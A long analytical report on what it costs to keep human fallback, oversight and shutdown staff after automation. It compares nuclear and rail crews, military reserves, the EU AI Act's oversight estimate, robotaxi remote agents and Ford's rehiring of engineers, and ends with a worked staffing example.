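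A general licence doesn't by itself remove anyone from the payroll. The larger savings come from staffing fewer positions or requiring less training. *Subpart F* (2021), an early draft by NRC staff, proposed replacing the fixed crew table with a staffing plan for each plant, backed by analysis of what its people would have to do. Plants that needed no human action in an accident could use "certified operators", whose training would be lighter than a licensed operator's but stricter than that of other equipment operators. The staff wanted to keep some requirements because these operators would still help to prevent accidents.

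The draft contained two alternative tests for such plants. The more lenient one required the design to meet its safety criteria without human help and to withstand human failures, such as leaving a system in the wrong configuration. The stricter one also ruled out reliance on active equipment, such as pumps, and on any passive feature that a plausible human mistake could disable. The difference matters because a reactor can need no help from its operators and still be vulnerable to their errors. Perkins Coie's description of the final rule is closer to the more lenient test.

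Supporters of smaller crews can point to the operators' part in the Three Mile Island accident. The strongest reason for caution is that the safety analysis covers only the accidents its designers thought of, and new designs have little operating history to reveal the others. In the 2021 draft, the NRC's staff raised the possible compromise of keeping a technical adviser on each shift until a new type of reactor had some operating experience. That would add a seat, at about $1.2 million a year, while the analysis is least proven. The price seems reasonable for a first plant, though perhaps not for the fiftieth identical one.

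Remote operation is less settled. Part 53 contemplates it along with reduced staffing, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a brief summary that names no approved plant. One crew in a distant control room could operate many small sites, but it would lose control if the connection failed. A developer would have to show that the reactor would stay safe until people could reach the site.

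*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor regulations in September 2026. The changes would cover existing plants as well as new applicants, and would include looser licensing of control-room staff. The safety argument for smaller crews is weaker for older reactors, because many still need pumps, power and people to remove decay heat.

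## Parallel operation and redundant staffing in other services

A second pilot and a minimum reactor crew are expensive mainly because somebody has to be present all the time. A service that can wait hours or days for people to take over has cheaper options, and some services give their standby staff other useful work. The baseline for comparing these arrangements is a service that needs 100 full-time posts when people do everything by hand. At $100,000 a post, that service costs $10 million a year.

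### Running the old process beside the new one

In parallel operation, people and the machine handle the same cases, and the organisation compares the results before it relies on the machine. Duplicating all the work keeps 100 people practised and able to take over without notice. It also costs as much as manual operation did, plus the cost of the machine and of investigating every disagreement. Three months would cost $2.5 million in wages.

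Full duplication is usually temporary because the organisation saves nothing on staff until it ends. It also becomes less informative, since after the two processes have agreed on 10,000 ordinary cases, comparing another 10,000 reveals very little. A good reason to continue is that some kinds of case haven't come up yet. For example, a payroll system that starts in April won't process its first year-end until months later.

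A sample can answer most of the same questions for much less. If the machine gets a share p of cases wrong, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the machine gets 1% of cases wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Suppose the 100 people used to handle a million cases a year, or one every ten and a half minutes per person. Repeating 300 cases by hand then takes 53 hours and costs about $3,000. With an error rate of 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 cases and costs about $30,000. People have to reach their answers without seeing the machine's, or they may copy its mistakes.

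Random samples are poor at finding faults in rare cases. If the machine fails only on a type of case that makes up one in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including at least one. The organisation should therefore pick out unusual cases to check and sample the routine ones lightly.

Permanently repeating a sample of the work by hand preserves skill more easily than it preserves the capacity to take over. Repeating 5% of the work takes five posts, or $500,000 a year. Five specialists doing all of it would be well practised, but they could absorb only 5% of the work if the machine failed. Having 100 employees with other jobs each spend 5% of their time on it would cost the same in wages and provide enough people for a full takeover. However, their other work would stop during the takeover, and 5% of their time may be too little practice.

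These figures cover labour only. A real changeover also involves two sets of software, double data entry and staff to reconcile the results. A reliable total for those costs would have to come from the audited accounts of an actual project.

### Attendants who can drive the train

The Docklands Light Railway in east London runs automated trains with an attendant on board. In *Things you only know if you're a DLR operator* (FitzGerald, 2019), Mike Warwicker, an attendant, says he drives trains to and from the depot and operates them by hand if they break down. The controls are hidden at the front, so the attendant has to walk there before taking over.

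Having one attendant per train avoids the overload that Waymo's remote agents faced in San Francisco. If the automation failed across the whole network, each train would still have somebody aboard who could move it.

Manual driving in passenger service seems to be rare, judging by the recollections of Backroom_boy and Mojo, two members of a rail forum. Backroom_boy described a train that stopped because the protection system wrongly detected another train ahead. The attendant cleared the line by driving the stopped train to the next station, where, as Backroom_boy remembered it, the railway took it out of service. An organisation copying the arrangement should decide whether it is paying for enough manual capacity to clear the line or to run a full timetable, because clearing the line takes much less.

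The best available pay figure comes from a job advertisement that Mattyblob copied to the same forum. It offered £45,000 a year for a 35-hour week, with half pay during training, for a 2020 start. If attendants are absent as often as the workers in the earlier coverage calculation, each is available for about 1,530 hours a year. A train in service for 18 hours a day then needs 4.3 attendants, who cost about £190,000 a year in salary. A conventional train with only a driver on board would need roughly the same number of people, so the automation saves few on-board posts, if any.

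But most of that £190,000 pays for other work. Attendants operate the doors and check tickets. The operator set them a target of 600 ticket scans a week while on ticket duty, according to *Docklands Light Railway*, a union page by RMT London Calling. Spread over 35 hours, that is one scan every three and a half minutes. The railway would have to pay somebody for this work even if its trains never broke down. The extra cost of the fallback is the training, the practice and any additional pay for being qualified to drive.

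At half pay, each month of training costs £1,875 in salary. The yearly cost of the fallback can't be calculated, because there is no reliable figure for how many months the training lasts or how much manual driving an attendant must do to stay qualified. Some of that driving is free, because trains have to go to and from the depot anyway. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift, although a routine depot run gives little practice in working out why a train has stopped.

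Under this arrangement, the same people provide the normal service and the fallback, so a strike removes both. The union page also records a successful ballot over pay in 2025.

### A second person on the train

A typical US freight train has an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. As a backup, the conductor mainly provides oversight and the ability to stop the train. If the engineer makes a mistake or collapses, the conductor can notice and apply the emergency brake.

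Railroads cut their train crews from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some now use one. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, made two the default in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). Smaller railroads may continue one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect. They may also start new ones that don't carry specified hazardous materials if they notify the regulator and meet safety conditions. The largest railroads must get approval by showing that one person would be at least as safe as two.

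The regulator estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, or $0.9 million a year. This is low for a rule about keeping a second person on trains because it includes no wages for that person. Most trains already had two people, so the regulator counted keeping the second as no change. The estimate covers the cost of meeting the conditions for running trains with one person. Two thirds of it, $4.4 million, pays for alerters, which stop a train when the engineer no longer responds and cost $20,000 each. Operating rules, notices, risk assessments and reports account for another $1.7 million, and the government's own administration for $0.5 million.

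The railroads argued that the largest cost was the wages they would have saved by moving to one-person crews. The objection is economically sound. If one person could run a train safely, keeping a second on duty around the clock would take five full-time employees, or $500,000 a year at $100,000 each. The total cost depends on how many trains would otherwise run without a conductor, and no reliable figure exists for that.

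The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2026) rejected the argument in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration*. The judges considered the lost savings speculative because railroads can still apply to use one person. They also cited the regulator's estimate for a stricter 2016 proposal, which put the net cost of employing second crew members at $2.01 million over ten years, out of a total of up to $27.7 million. The crew cost works out at about $290,000 a year, roughly enough to employ three people at $100,000 each, so it can't be a measure of what railroads would save by removing conductors across the country.

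Another objection was that railroads would lose some freight to driverless trucks if they had to keep two people on each train. *Rail-Truck Competition in an Era of Automation Technology* (Burton, 2022), which the railroads' association submitted to the regulator, assumed that driverless trucks would cut road freight costs by 29%, from 11.3 to 8.0 cents to move a ton one mile, and that railroads with two-person crews would find no other savings. A fallback can become unaffordable when competitors don't have to pay for one. But the study's assumption of a fixed two-person crew is stricter than the final rule, and assuming no other savings makes the loss look larger.

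The regulator put no money value on the benefits because it lacked the data. It noted that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by 41% between 2013 and 2022, but most trains had two people throughout that period, so the increase is weak evidence about the danger of having one. In 2019 the same agency had dropped the earlier proposal because its accident data didn't show that one-person trains were less safe. The industry still makes this point. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR Statement on FRA’s Final Crew-Size Rule* (2024) called the regulation "unfounded and unnecessary".

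The better case for a second person is that the conductor has several tasks. An alerter takes over one of them for only $20,000, but it can't set hand brakes, help clear a blocked road crossing for an ambulance or tell firefighters what is in the cars. In 2013 a train of crude oil with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and 47 people died. Later that year, after a collision at Casselton, North Dakota, a larger crew helped stop an oil fire from getting out of control. Two accidents can't show how much difference crew size makes on average, but they show why a regulator might want to act before statistics are available.

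The federal two-person crew rule took effect in June 2024, and the court upheld it on 11 August 2026. The vote was two to one, according to the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen. The union praised the Trump administration for defending the rule, which it had inherited. *AAR: Eliminate Federal Two-Man Crew Mandate* reports that the railroads' association has also asked the Department of Transportation to repeal the rule.

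### Part-time reserves

Military reservists live as civilians and train for a few weeks a year. *Requiring the Use of Fully Burdened and Life Cycle Personnel Costs* (2019), by the Reserve Forces Policy Board, which advises the US defence secretary on reserves, compares their cost with that of full-time troops. In the 2018 budget, a reservist cost the Defense Department $107,122, or 28.6% of the $374,798 for a full-time service member.

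The ratio depends heavily on which items are included. The first two rows of the table give the board's own figures, and the other rows show the total recalculated without two large items.

| Costs included | Reservist | Full-time member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Defense Department costs | $107,122 | $374,798 | 28.6% |
| Pay and benefits only | $36,767 | $114,491 | 32.1% |
| All except research and testing | $66,146 | $333,822 | 19.8% |
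| All except equipment purchases | $105,355 | $287,292 | 36.7% |

The board assigned $40,976 of research spending to each full-time member and each reservist, which makes up more than a third of the reservist's cost. That spending would barely change if the Pentagon replaced full-time troops with reservists, so a planner deciding between them should leave it out. Equipment lowers the reservist's relative cost, because the budget assigned $87,506 of purchases to each full-time member and only $1,767 to each reservist. An organisation whose reserve needs its own working equipment can't assume such a low figure.

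The relative cost of a reservist depends just as much on how often they serve. The board also used an Air Force model that compares people of the same rank and leaves out research, equipment purchases and construction. In a year with only the normal 39 days of training, a reservist costs 20% to 23% as much as a full-time member. Over five years that include one year-long deployment and 60 days of training the year before it, the ratio is 29% to 34%. Over a 20-year career with four deployments, it is 43% to 46%. Deployments are equally frequent in the last two cases, so the increase between them probably reflects pensions and other costs after service ends.

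Reservists are expensive per day of work. The senior officer in the model costs $42,400 for 39 days, or nearly $1,100 a day, while the full-time equivalent costs $212,300 a year, or about $580 per calendar day. This is partly because a training weekend counts as four drills, each of which earns a day's basic pay, as the Eleventh Quadrennial Review of Military Compensation describes. The reservist still costs less over the year because he or she is available but mostly unpaid on the other 326 days.

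According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force reserve organisations called themselves the cheaper option, while Air Force headquarters argued that reservists and full-time troops cost the same once activated. Both had a point, because reservists cost less until they are called up, when they can cost as much as full-time troops. They therefore suit work that rarely arises, and their cost advantage shrinks with each call-up. The policy board has an interest in presenting reserves as good value, but its own model shows the same pattern.

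The low cost of reservists also depends on how much notice they get. The head of the Air Force Reserve once told Congress that reservists could respond within 72 hours and that about 3.5 of them served for the cost of one full-time airman, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the policy board's model includes 21 extra days of training in the year before a deployment. Three days may be enough to assemble experienced people for a familiar job, while a long or difficult one takes more preparation.

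Civilian organisations would find it hard to copy the reserves' supply of people already trained through full-time work. Reserve officers in that testimony had about 15 years of experience on average, compared with 11 for full-time officers, and the policy board notes that the full-time force pays for much of the reserves' training. A company could similarly pay former claims handlers or programmers to train for a few weeks a year after an AI takes over their work, relying on skills they had built over years of full-time work. Once those people retire, the company would have to train replacements from scratch, and 20% of a salary would no longer cover the cost.

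### What the notice is worth

An organisation can combine a small crew on duty with a larger reserve. Suppose five of the 100 posts are enough to keep the service safe for three days, and reservists cover the other 95 at the Air Force's training-year ratio. The fallback then costs the equivalent of 24 to 27 full-time posts, or $2.4 million to $2.7 million a year, instead of $10 million. If five people can't keep the service safe for three days, the reservists will arrive too late to help.

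The table puts the arrangements in the same units. The reserve figures rest on the untested assumption that civilian reservists would cost the same share of a full-time salary as Air Force reservists.

| Arrangement | What is ready | Notice | Posts paid for per 100 manual posts | Yearly cost at $100,000 a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parallel running | The whole manual process | None | 100, plus reconciliation | $10 million or more |
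| 5% sample done by specialists | 5% of manual capacity | None | 5 | $0.5 million |
| 5% sample shared among 100 staff | Full capacity with limited practice | Time to leave other work | 5 | $0.5 million |
| Docklands attendants | A person on each train who can drive it | Walk to the controls | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Second train crew member | Someone to check, assist and stop the train | None | 100 per 100 engineers' posts | $10 million |
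| Reserve, training only | Experienced part-time staff | About three days | 20–23 | $2.0–2.3 million |
| Reserve, called up one year in five | Experienced part-time staff | Three days or more | 29–34 | $2.9–3.4 million |

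## What organisations using AI have budgeted, and what rehiring has cost

Regulators tell airlines, nuclear plants and railways how many people to keep, or how often those people must practise. Organisations that use AI mostly decide this for themselves and rarely publish what they spend. The nearest thing to an official price is an estimate that the European Commission paid a group of research and consulting firms to produce while it was preparing its AI Act. They estimated what compliance would cost, including the cost of human oversight.

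### One tenth of a data scientist

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, put the cost of overseeing an average AI system at €7,764 a year.

| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | One tenth of a full-time post | €6,400 |
| Software | Extra tools, for example to spot anomalies | €500 |
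| Staff time | 27 hours at €32 an hour | €864 |
| Total | | €7,764 |

The estimate for staff time breaks the legal duty into activities and multiplies the estimated minutes for each by a wage. Ten of the 27 hours go to hiring, nine to software upgrades and eight to training. The plan calls for "extensive" training, but the estimate includes eight hours of it, which cost €256 at this wage.

The average system in the study costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting all five proposed requirements (oversight, training data, record-keeping, information for users, and robustness and accuracy) would cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. Oversight makes up about a quarter of that yearly cost. Development is a one-off cost but compliance recurs every year, so the 17% understates the cost of compliance for a system that stays in use for a long time. Over five years, oversight alone would cost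 up to €38,820, or 23% of the development cost.

A tenth of a post is about 175 hours a year, or 48 minutes per working day. Keeping one seat staffed around the clock takes 5.0 posts, fifty times as much. The estimate implies €64,000 per post, so continuous cover would cost €320,000 a year, nearly twice the price of the system.

That comparison is unfair for the many systems that don't need anyone watching overnight. But a tenth of a post can be too little even for daytime work. Renda and colleagues describe one kind of oversight in which a person approves each decision, such as rejecting a social security claim, before it takes effect. If each review takes ten minutes, 175 hours is enough for 1,050 decisions a year, or about five per working day. They also describe limits that engineers build in at the design stage, such as preventing a driverless car from operating in poor visibility, which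 may need hardly any staff time afterwards. An average across both kinds is of little use to an organisation that knows which one it needs.

The estimate also includes no time for practising without the AI. If 20 caseworkers each spent 5% of their time deciding claims unaided, they would use one full post, or €64,000 at the same wage, which is about eight times the whole oversight budget. The estimate also doesn't cover anyone who could take the work back. A data scientist may be able to notice that a claims system is behaving strangely, and stop it, without knowing how to decide a claim. The €7,764 therefore buys a little oversight competence, perhaps some shutdown competence, and no manual competence. The proposed rules didn't require manual competence, so the study wasn't wrong to leave it out.

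Renda and colleagues wrote that the oversight requirement was hard to fit into their method because nobody knew what kind of oversight regulators would accept, how many existing systems fell short or whether some would need redesigning. Most experts at a workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate for all staff, including the data scientist, would raise the oversight estimate to €15,028. The study also left out external legal advice, for which it found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. At the top rate, an eight-hour day would cost €12,800, more than the study's original estimate for a year of oversight.

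### The argument over €31 billion

The study became controversial because of its totals. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used it to argue that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years (Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). CEPS, the research institute that had led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this was a gross exaggeration.

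Both sides were working from the same cost per system. Adding up the study's yearly projections shows where they parted.

| Assumptions | EU cost, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, no existing compliance, fast market growth | €31.3 billion |
| 10% of systems, some existing compliance, fast market growth | €2.4 billion |
| 10% of systems, some existing compliance, slow market growth | €1.0 billion |

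Most of the difference comes from the 10%. The Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a university place, and the Commission expected these to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. The rest comes from work companies would do anyway, such as checking that their systems are accurate. The study projected that this overlap would reduce the average cost per system from €29,277 to €18,629 by 2025.

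CEPS has the stronger argument, since it makes little sense to count the cost of duties for AI systems that don't have them. But its 10% was also an assumption, and it accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge it. The two sides disagreed about how many systems would need an overseer. Neither questioned the €7,764 estimate of what an overseer costs, so the dispute doesn't help confirm that figure.

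Mueller also warned that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. According to CEPS, that figure probably combines two of the study's estimates: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (a company's documented procedure for controlling its products) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already has such a system avoids the setup cost. For other companies, the maximum setup cost equals 25 to 43 years of human oversight at the study's estimates, so the cost of oversight is unlikely to be what deters a small developer.

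### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, which develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to supply those people. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

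It is useful for a training requirement to also cover authority and support. Overseers add little ability to shut a system down if they need a manager's permission to stop it when they see it is wrong, or if they are responsible for so many cases that they have no time to look at any of them.

But the article doesn't specify how a deployer should keep its overseers competent. Unlike the rules for US airline pilots and nuclear operators, it sets no minimum amount of practice. It also doesn't set an interval for recurrent training, require a test of unaided performance, or limit how long a replacement may take to train. Its third paragraph, as reproduced in *Article 26*, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

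Much could still depend on how the word "necessary" is interpreted. A regulator might argue that somebody who hasn't judged a case without the AI for two years no longer has the necessary competence to oversee it. The deployer could reply that the law requires competence in oversight, not in the job itself. The regulator's argument seems stronger for tasks such as reading scans, where spotting a wrong answer takes much the same skill as finding the right one.

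Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so a provider could also make its customers pay for unaided practice by requiring a minimum amount in those instructions. It has little commercial reason to do so, because every required hour would make its product more expensive to use than a rival's.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*. This is one of the few places where the Act specifies a number of people. The rule roughly doubles the staff time per match, but it doesn't require two people to be on duty all day.

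These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, it is 2 August 2028. The consolidated text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendment left the standard for overseers unchanged. Some companies will prepare early, but there can't be a full year of actual compliance costs to compare with the 2021 forecast before the end of 2028.

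### Staffing behind driverless vehicles

Driverless-vehicle companies have disclosed more about their human staff than most users of AI have, largely in replies to US Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven of them. His office published the replies together, starting with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a company that runs driverless trucks.

In its letter, Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as a trade secret, but it has 70 agents on duty for just over 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Many of those cars are parked or charging at any given time. At the average of 15 miles an hour assumed earlier, four million miles a week means that about 1,600 cars are moving on average, or 23 per agent. Keeping 70 agents on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours of work a week. The fleet gives 400,000 rides a week, which leaves only 1.8 minutes of agent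 time per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for a request.

These figures count people on duty. The number employed is several times larger because people work in shifts. Waymo describes nine-hour shifts that overlap by an hour, so each seat needs three people a day, which fits the earlier estimate of about 350 agents employed.

Aurora also operates around the clock, but its staff work twelve-hour shifts, four one week and three the next. Each seat needs 14 shifts a week and each person works an average of 3.5, so four people can fill the seat if nobody is absent. Allowing for holidays and sickness at the usual rate raises that to 4.8. Longer shifts therefore save very little and may reduce alertness.

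May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, avoids most of this expense by operating mainly in the daytime. Most of its assistants finish at 6 pm, so filling one shift every day of the year takes only 1.7 people. Its breaks are generous, at ten minutes for every 75 worked, so an assistant is active for 6 hours 55 minutes of a shift lasting 7 hours 45 minutes. The same break policy would raise a round-the-clock service's coverage factor from 5.0 to 5.6 if no seat could ever be left empty.

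Replacements don't take long to train. Motional, another robotaxi developer, says its training takes about 60 days, compared with 18 months for a nuclear operator at Southern Nuclear. If a fifth of Waymo's 350 agents left each year and their replacements took 60 days to train, Waymo would need only about 12 trainees at a time. It also retrains and recertifies every agent twice a year, as often as US airline pilots have recurrent training. Outsiders can't work out what share of the agents' time this takes without knowing how long the sessions last.

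The companies have bought different abilities with this staff. Tesla's operators can drive a stuck car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour, as a last resort. Tesla says this avoids waiting for somebody to retrieve the car. In San Francisco, police officers and firefighters ended up retrieving cars for Waymo. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tracks how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service when they are overloaded. This is a cheap protection if the company acts before requests pile up, but cars already on the road when a blackout begins will still need help.

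All seven companies say that the vehicle's software makes the final decision and can refuse bad advice, which would make the skill of remote staff less important. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, gives a reason to doubt this. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an agent's mistake can affect what the car does on the road, so a company that saves money on training risks unsafe driving as well as slower responses.

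Remote agents are also a small part of the workforce that remains after automation. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes a model by researchers at George Washington University, who drew on company documents, observations of commercial services and interviews with 27 experts. In the model, replacing traditional taxis with robotaxis cuts frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, leaving 24 to 43 jobs for every 100 in the old service, in roles such as cleaning, maintenance, customer support and field response. By comparison, Waymo's 350 agents are about 4% of the nearly 8,000 drivers who would be needed to cover its mileage. The model's result depends on its assumptions about how many cars each worker can support. Even if those are right, most of the remaining staff keep the normal service running, so counting them all as a human fallback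 would greatly exaggerate the fallback's cost.

### Ford's 350 engineers

A company that keeps too few experienced people may have to find them again later. In June 2026, Ford said that it had relied too heavily on AI to check the quality of its vehicles and had spent three years bringing in 350 veteran engineers to fix the resulting problems (Quartz, 2026). Not all 350 were rehired, though some headlines said they were. GoAuto reports that Ford "brought back, hired or promoted" them, and HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails to deliver* says that many were former employees while others came from suppliers.

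It is also unclear how many of the engineers had lost their jobs to AI. *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said some of the most experienced engineers had left before the company could build their knowledge into its automated systems. He said AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it". His account suggests that Ford's problem was failing to plan for departures at least as much as making layoffs it later regretted.

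The engineers are not a standby either. Motor1 reports that they train younger staff and help to reprogram the AI, and Ford also uses 900 AI-powered cameras to detect defects. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) also gives mentoring and gains from AI as Ford's reasons for wanting them. Assuming each engineer costs $200,000 a year, the group costs $70 million a year, but that money pays for everyday engineering. Motor1 concludes that the engineers are training their own replacements. If so, Ford could be short of the same knowledge again in a few years, unless the younger engineers get enough practice to acquire it.

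The early results look good. Ford rose from 10th place to become the highest-ranked mainstream brand in the JD Power Initial Quality Study, which counts the problems owners report in their first 90 days. The engineers probably helped, but a carmaker changes many things in three years, and Ford has an interest in presenting its latest decision as a success. Ninety days is also too short for many defects to appear. Motor1 notes that Ford was on course for fewer recalls in 2026, but those recalls might affect more vehicles.

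### Why a rehiring bill is not the value of a standby

The cost of rehiring can differ greatly from what a company would have saved by keeping people in reserve. Suppose a company can keep 20 experienced people on standby for $2 million a year, and has a one-in-ten chance each year of needing them. Without them, it would have to recruit 20 people at $50,000 each, or $1 million in total. The expected cost of rehiring is therefore $100,000 a year, which makes the standby look like a waste of money.

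This leaves out the damage that the failure does while the company is recruiting. If the standby would prevent all of that damage, it breaks even when a tenth of the combined damage and recruitment bill equals $2 million, which happens when the damage reaches $19 million. The recruitment bill is then only a twentieth of the total at stake, so knowing it precisely would hardly help the company decide. An estimate of how long recruitment takes and how much harm each week of delay does would help much more.

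Rehiring doesn't prove that the original cut was wrong, either. A company that eliminates those 20 posts and fills them again three years later has saved $6 million in wages and spent $1 million on recruitment. It comes out ahead unless mistakes made in the meantime cost more than $5 million. Judging Ford's three years of hiring would require the same comparison between the wages it saved and the cost of warranty repairs, recalls and lost customers.

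Surveys of managers can show how often companies have refilled posts they cut because of AI. They would be evidence of the value of keeping staff on standby only if they also covered how long the posts stayed empty, what went wrong in the meantime and whether the new hires do the old job, since a post can reopen simply because business has grown. Such surveys also miss companies that needed their former staff back but couldn't get them. These companies may have lost the most, yet they would record no rehiring cost. Forecasts that many companies will rehire are even weaker evidence, because they predict how common rehiring will be without measuring its cost.

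## A worked comparison of manual, oversight and shutdown competence

An organisation that has just automated a function must decide which abilities to keep before it knows whether it will need them. Take a hypothetical office where 100 people, each costing $100,000 a year, used to decide a million cases a year by hand. AI now decides all of them. The office could keep any combination of manual, oversight and shutdown competence. The cost formula gives the cost of each under the assumptions in the table.

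| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Working year | 1,750 hours, or about 220 days | Staffing benchmarks |
| People needed for essential service | 20 of the original 100 | Hypothetical |
| Loss of manual capacity | 10% each half-year, from departures and fading skill | Hypothetical |
| Lead time for replacements | 18 months | Nuclear operators |
| Heavy practice | One week in six | Nuclear operators |
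| Light practice | Four days a year | Airline pilots, middle of the range |
| Time to review one AI decision | Five minutes | Hypothetical |
| On-call pay | $1,000 a week | Hypothetical |
| Price of the AI | $1 a case | Hypothetical |

### Why 20 people means holding 28

If the office starts training replacements on the day the AI fails, its reserve shrinks by 10% three times before they qualify. To have 20 people left then, the office must start with 20/0.9³, or 28 after rounding up. The lead-time rule from Gan and Gan gives 25, because it is based on capacity at the start of each period and so counts two losses instead of three. People leave throughout the half-year, so 28 is the safer number.

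| How the office keeps 28 people | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Idle, with no other duties | $2,800,000 |
| Other jobs, practising one week in six | $467,000 |
| Other jobs, practising four days a year | $51,000 |

The last figure is probably too low because, unlike airline pilots, the office's staff would get no other practice. Even if the four days were well spaced, they could lose about a third of their trained accuracy between sessions and make many more mistakes when they took over. Extra staff can make up for slow work but not for wrong decisions.

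The $51,000 is more believable if the other job uses the same skill every day. For example, the 28 people might decide appeals against the AI's decisions. The office would then have to record how much practice they get. Gan and Gan describe how the FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to build manual flying into ordinary flights. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

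Giving reserve staff other jobs also creates a cost when the AI fails, because they have to leave those jobs. If 20 people leave for 18 months, the office loses 30 person-years of their normal work, or $3 million if that work is worth what the office pays for it. An idle reserve avoids this loss but costs $2.3 million more every year. It would pay for itself only if 18-month failures began about every 15 months, which is impossible because each would start before the last had ended. Idle staff therefore make sense only if people must take over at once or if their other work is worth far more than their wages.

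The reserve also needs new members. If the whole 10% loss comes from departures, 2.8 people leave every half-year. Training a replacement takes 18 months, so about 8.4 people are in training at any time. They cost $840,000 a year if they train full-time, or $140,000 if they have other jobs, train one week in six and still qualify within 18 months.

A steady intake allows a smaller reserve. If two trainees qualify every six months, even during a failure, 20 qualified people and six trainees are enough. With everyone practising or training one week in six, this costs $433,000 a year, compared with $607,000 for 28 qualified people and their trainees. The larger reserve protects the office if the intake stops, which could easily happen if the instructors have to stop teaching to take over live cases.

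These figures exclude equipment and lost output. Suppose a system for practising on old cases costs $200,000 a year, including an instructor. If 28 people instead practised on live cases one week in six, they would decide about 46,700 cases a year. If people get one more case in a hundred wrong than the AI does, they would make 467 extra mistakes, which would cost $47,000 a year at $100 each or $467,000 at $1,000 each. Live practice would also save $47,000 a year in AI fees, so the practice system is cheaper once a mistake costs more than about $530.

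Guaranteeing the full service would take 100/0.9³, or 138 people. If they were otherwise idle, they would cost $13.8 million a year, more than the $10 million the office paid before automation. If they had other jobs and practised one week in six, they would cost $2.3 million a year, but the organisation would need 138 employees whose other work could stop for a year and a half.

### How many reviewers the AI needs

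Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 6.0 full-time posts, including one week in six for training. This costs $600,000 a year, dozens of times the €7,764 that the European Commission's consultants estimated for human oversight of an average AI system.

At five minutes per decision, one continuously staffed seat can review about 105,000 cases a year, or a tenth of the office's million. Because AI is cheap, the volume may grow. The table shows how the cost of reviewers changes if the AI's output reaches five million cases.

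| What reviewers check | 1 million cases | 5 million cases |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sample of 36,000 a year | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| 10% of decisions | $0.6 million | $2.9 million |
| Every decision | $5.7 million | $28.6 million |

These figures assume that reviews can wait until somebody is at work. If a reviewer must always be present, the minimum is $600,000, even for the fixed sample.

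A fixed sample can show how often the AI goes wrong at either volume, but it doesn't stop most individual errors from taking effect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, identifies two properties of a task that help show which kind of checking it needs. Verifiability is how easily somebody can check the result, and reversibility is how far they can undo its effects. The office can sample decisions that are easy to correct later, but it should review irreversible ones before they take effect.

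Reviewing every decision can cancel out the savings from automation. The office's staff used to spend 10.5 minutes on each case. If a review takes more than 8.75 minutes, checking every decision costs over $10 million a year, so the office would save nothing even if the AI were free. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that, for high-consequence tasks, the cost of monitoring an AI can make a human the cheaper choice.

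The five minutes is therefore one of the most important assumptions in the example, but little evidence supports any particular value. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but they give no number. Research on human managers suggests the answer depends on the task.

Adding reviewers can also move the bottleneck to the people who settle disagreements. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9%. Each chair's load grew from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. If reviewers in the office checked 100,000 decisions a year and referred 5% of them to a senior colleague who spent 20 minutes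 on each, the referrals would take nearly one more full-time post.

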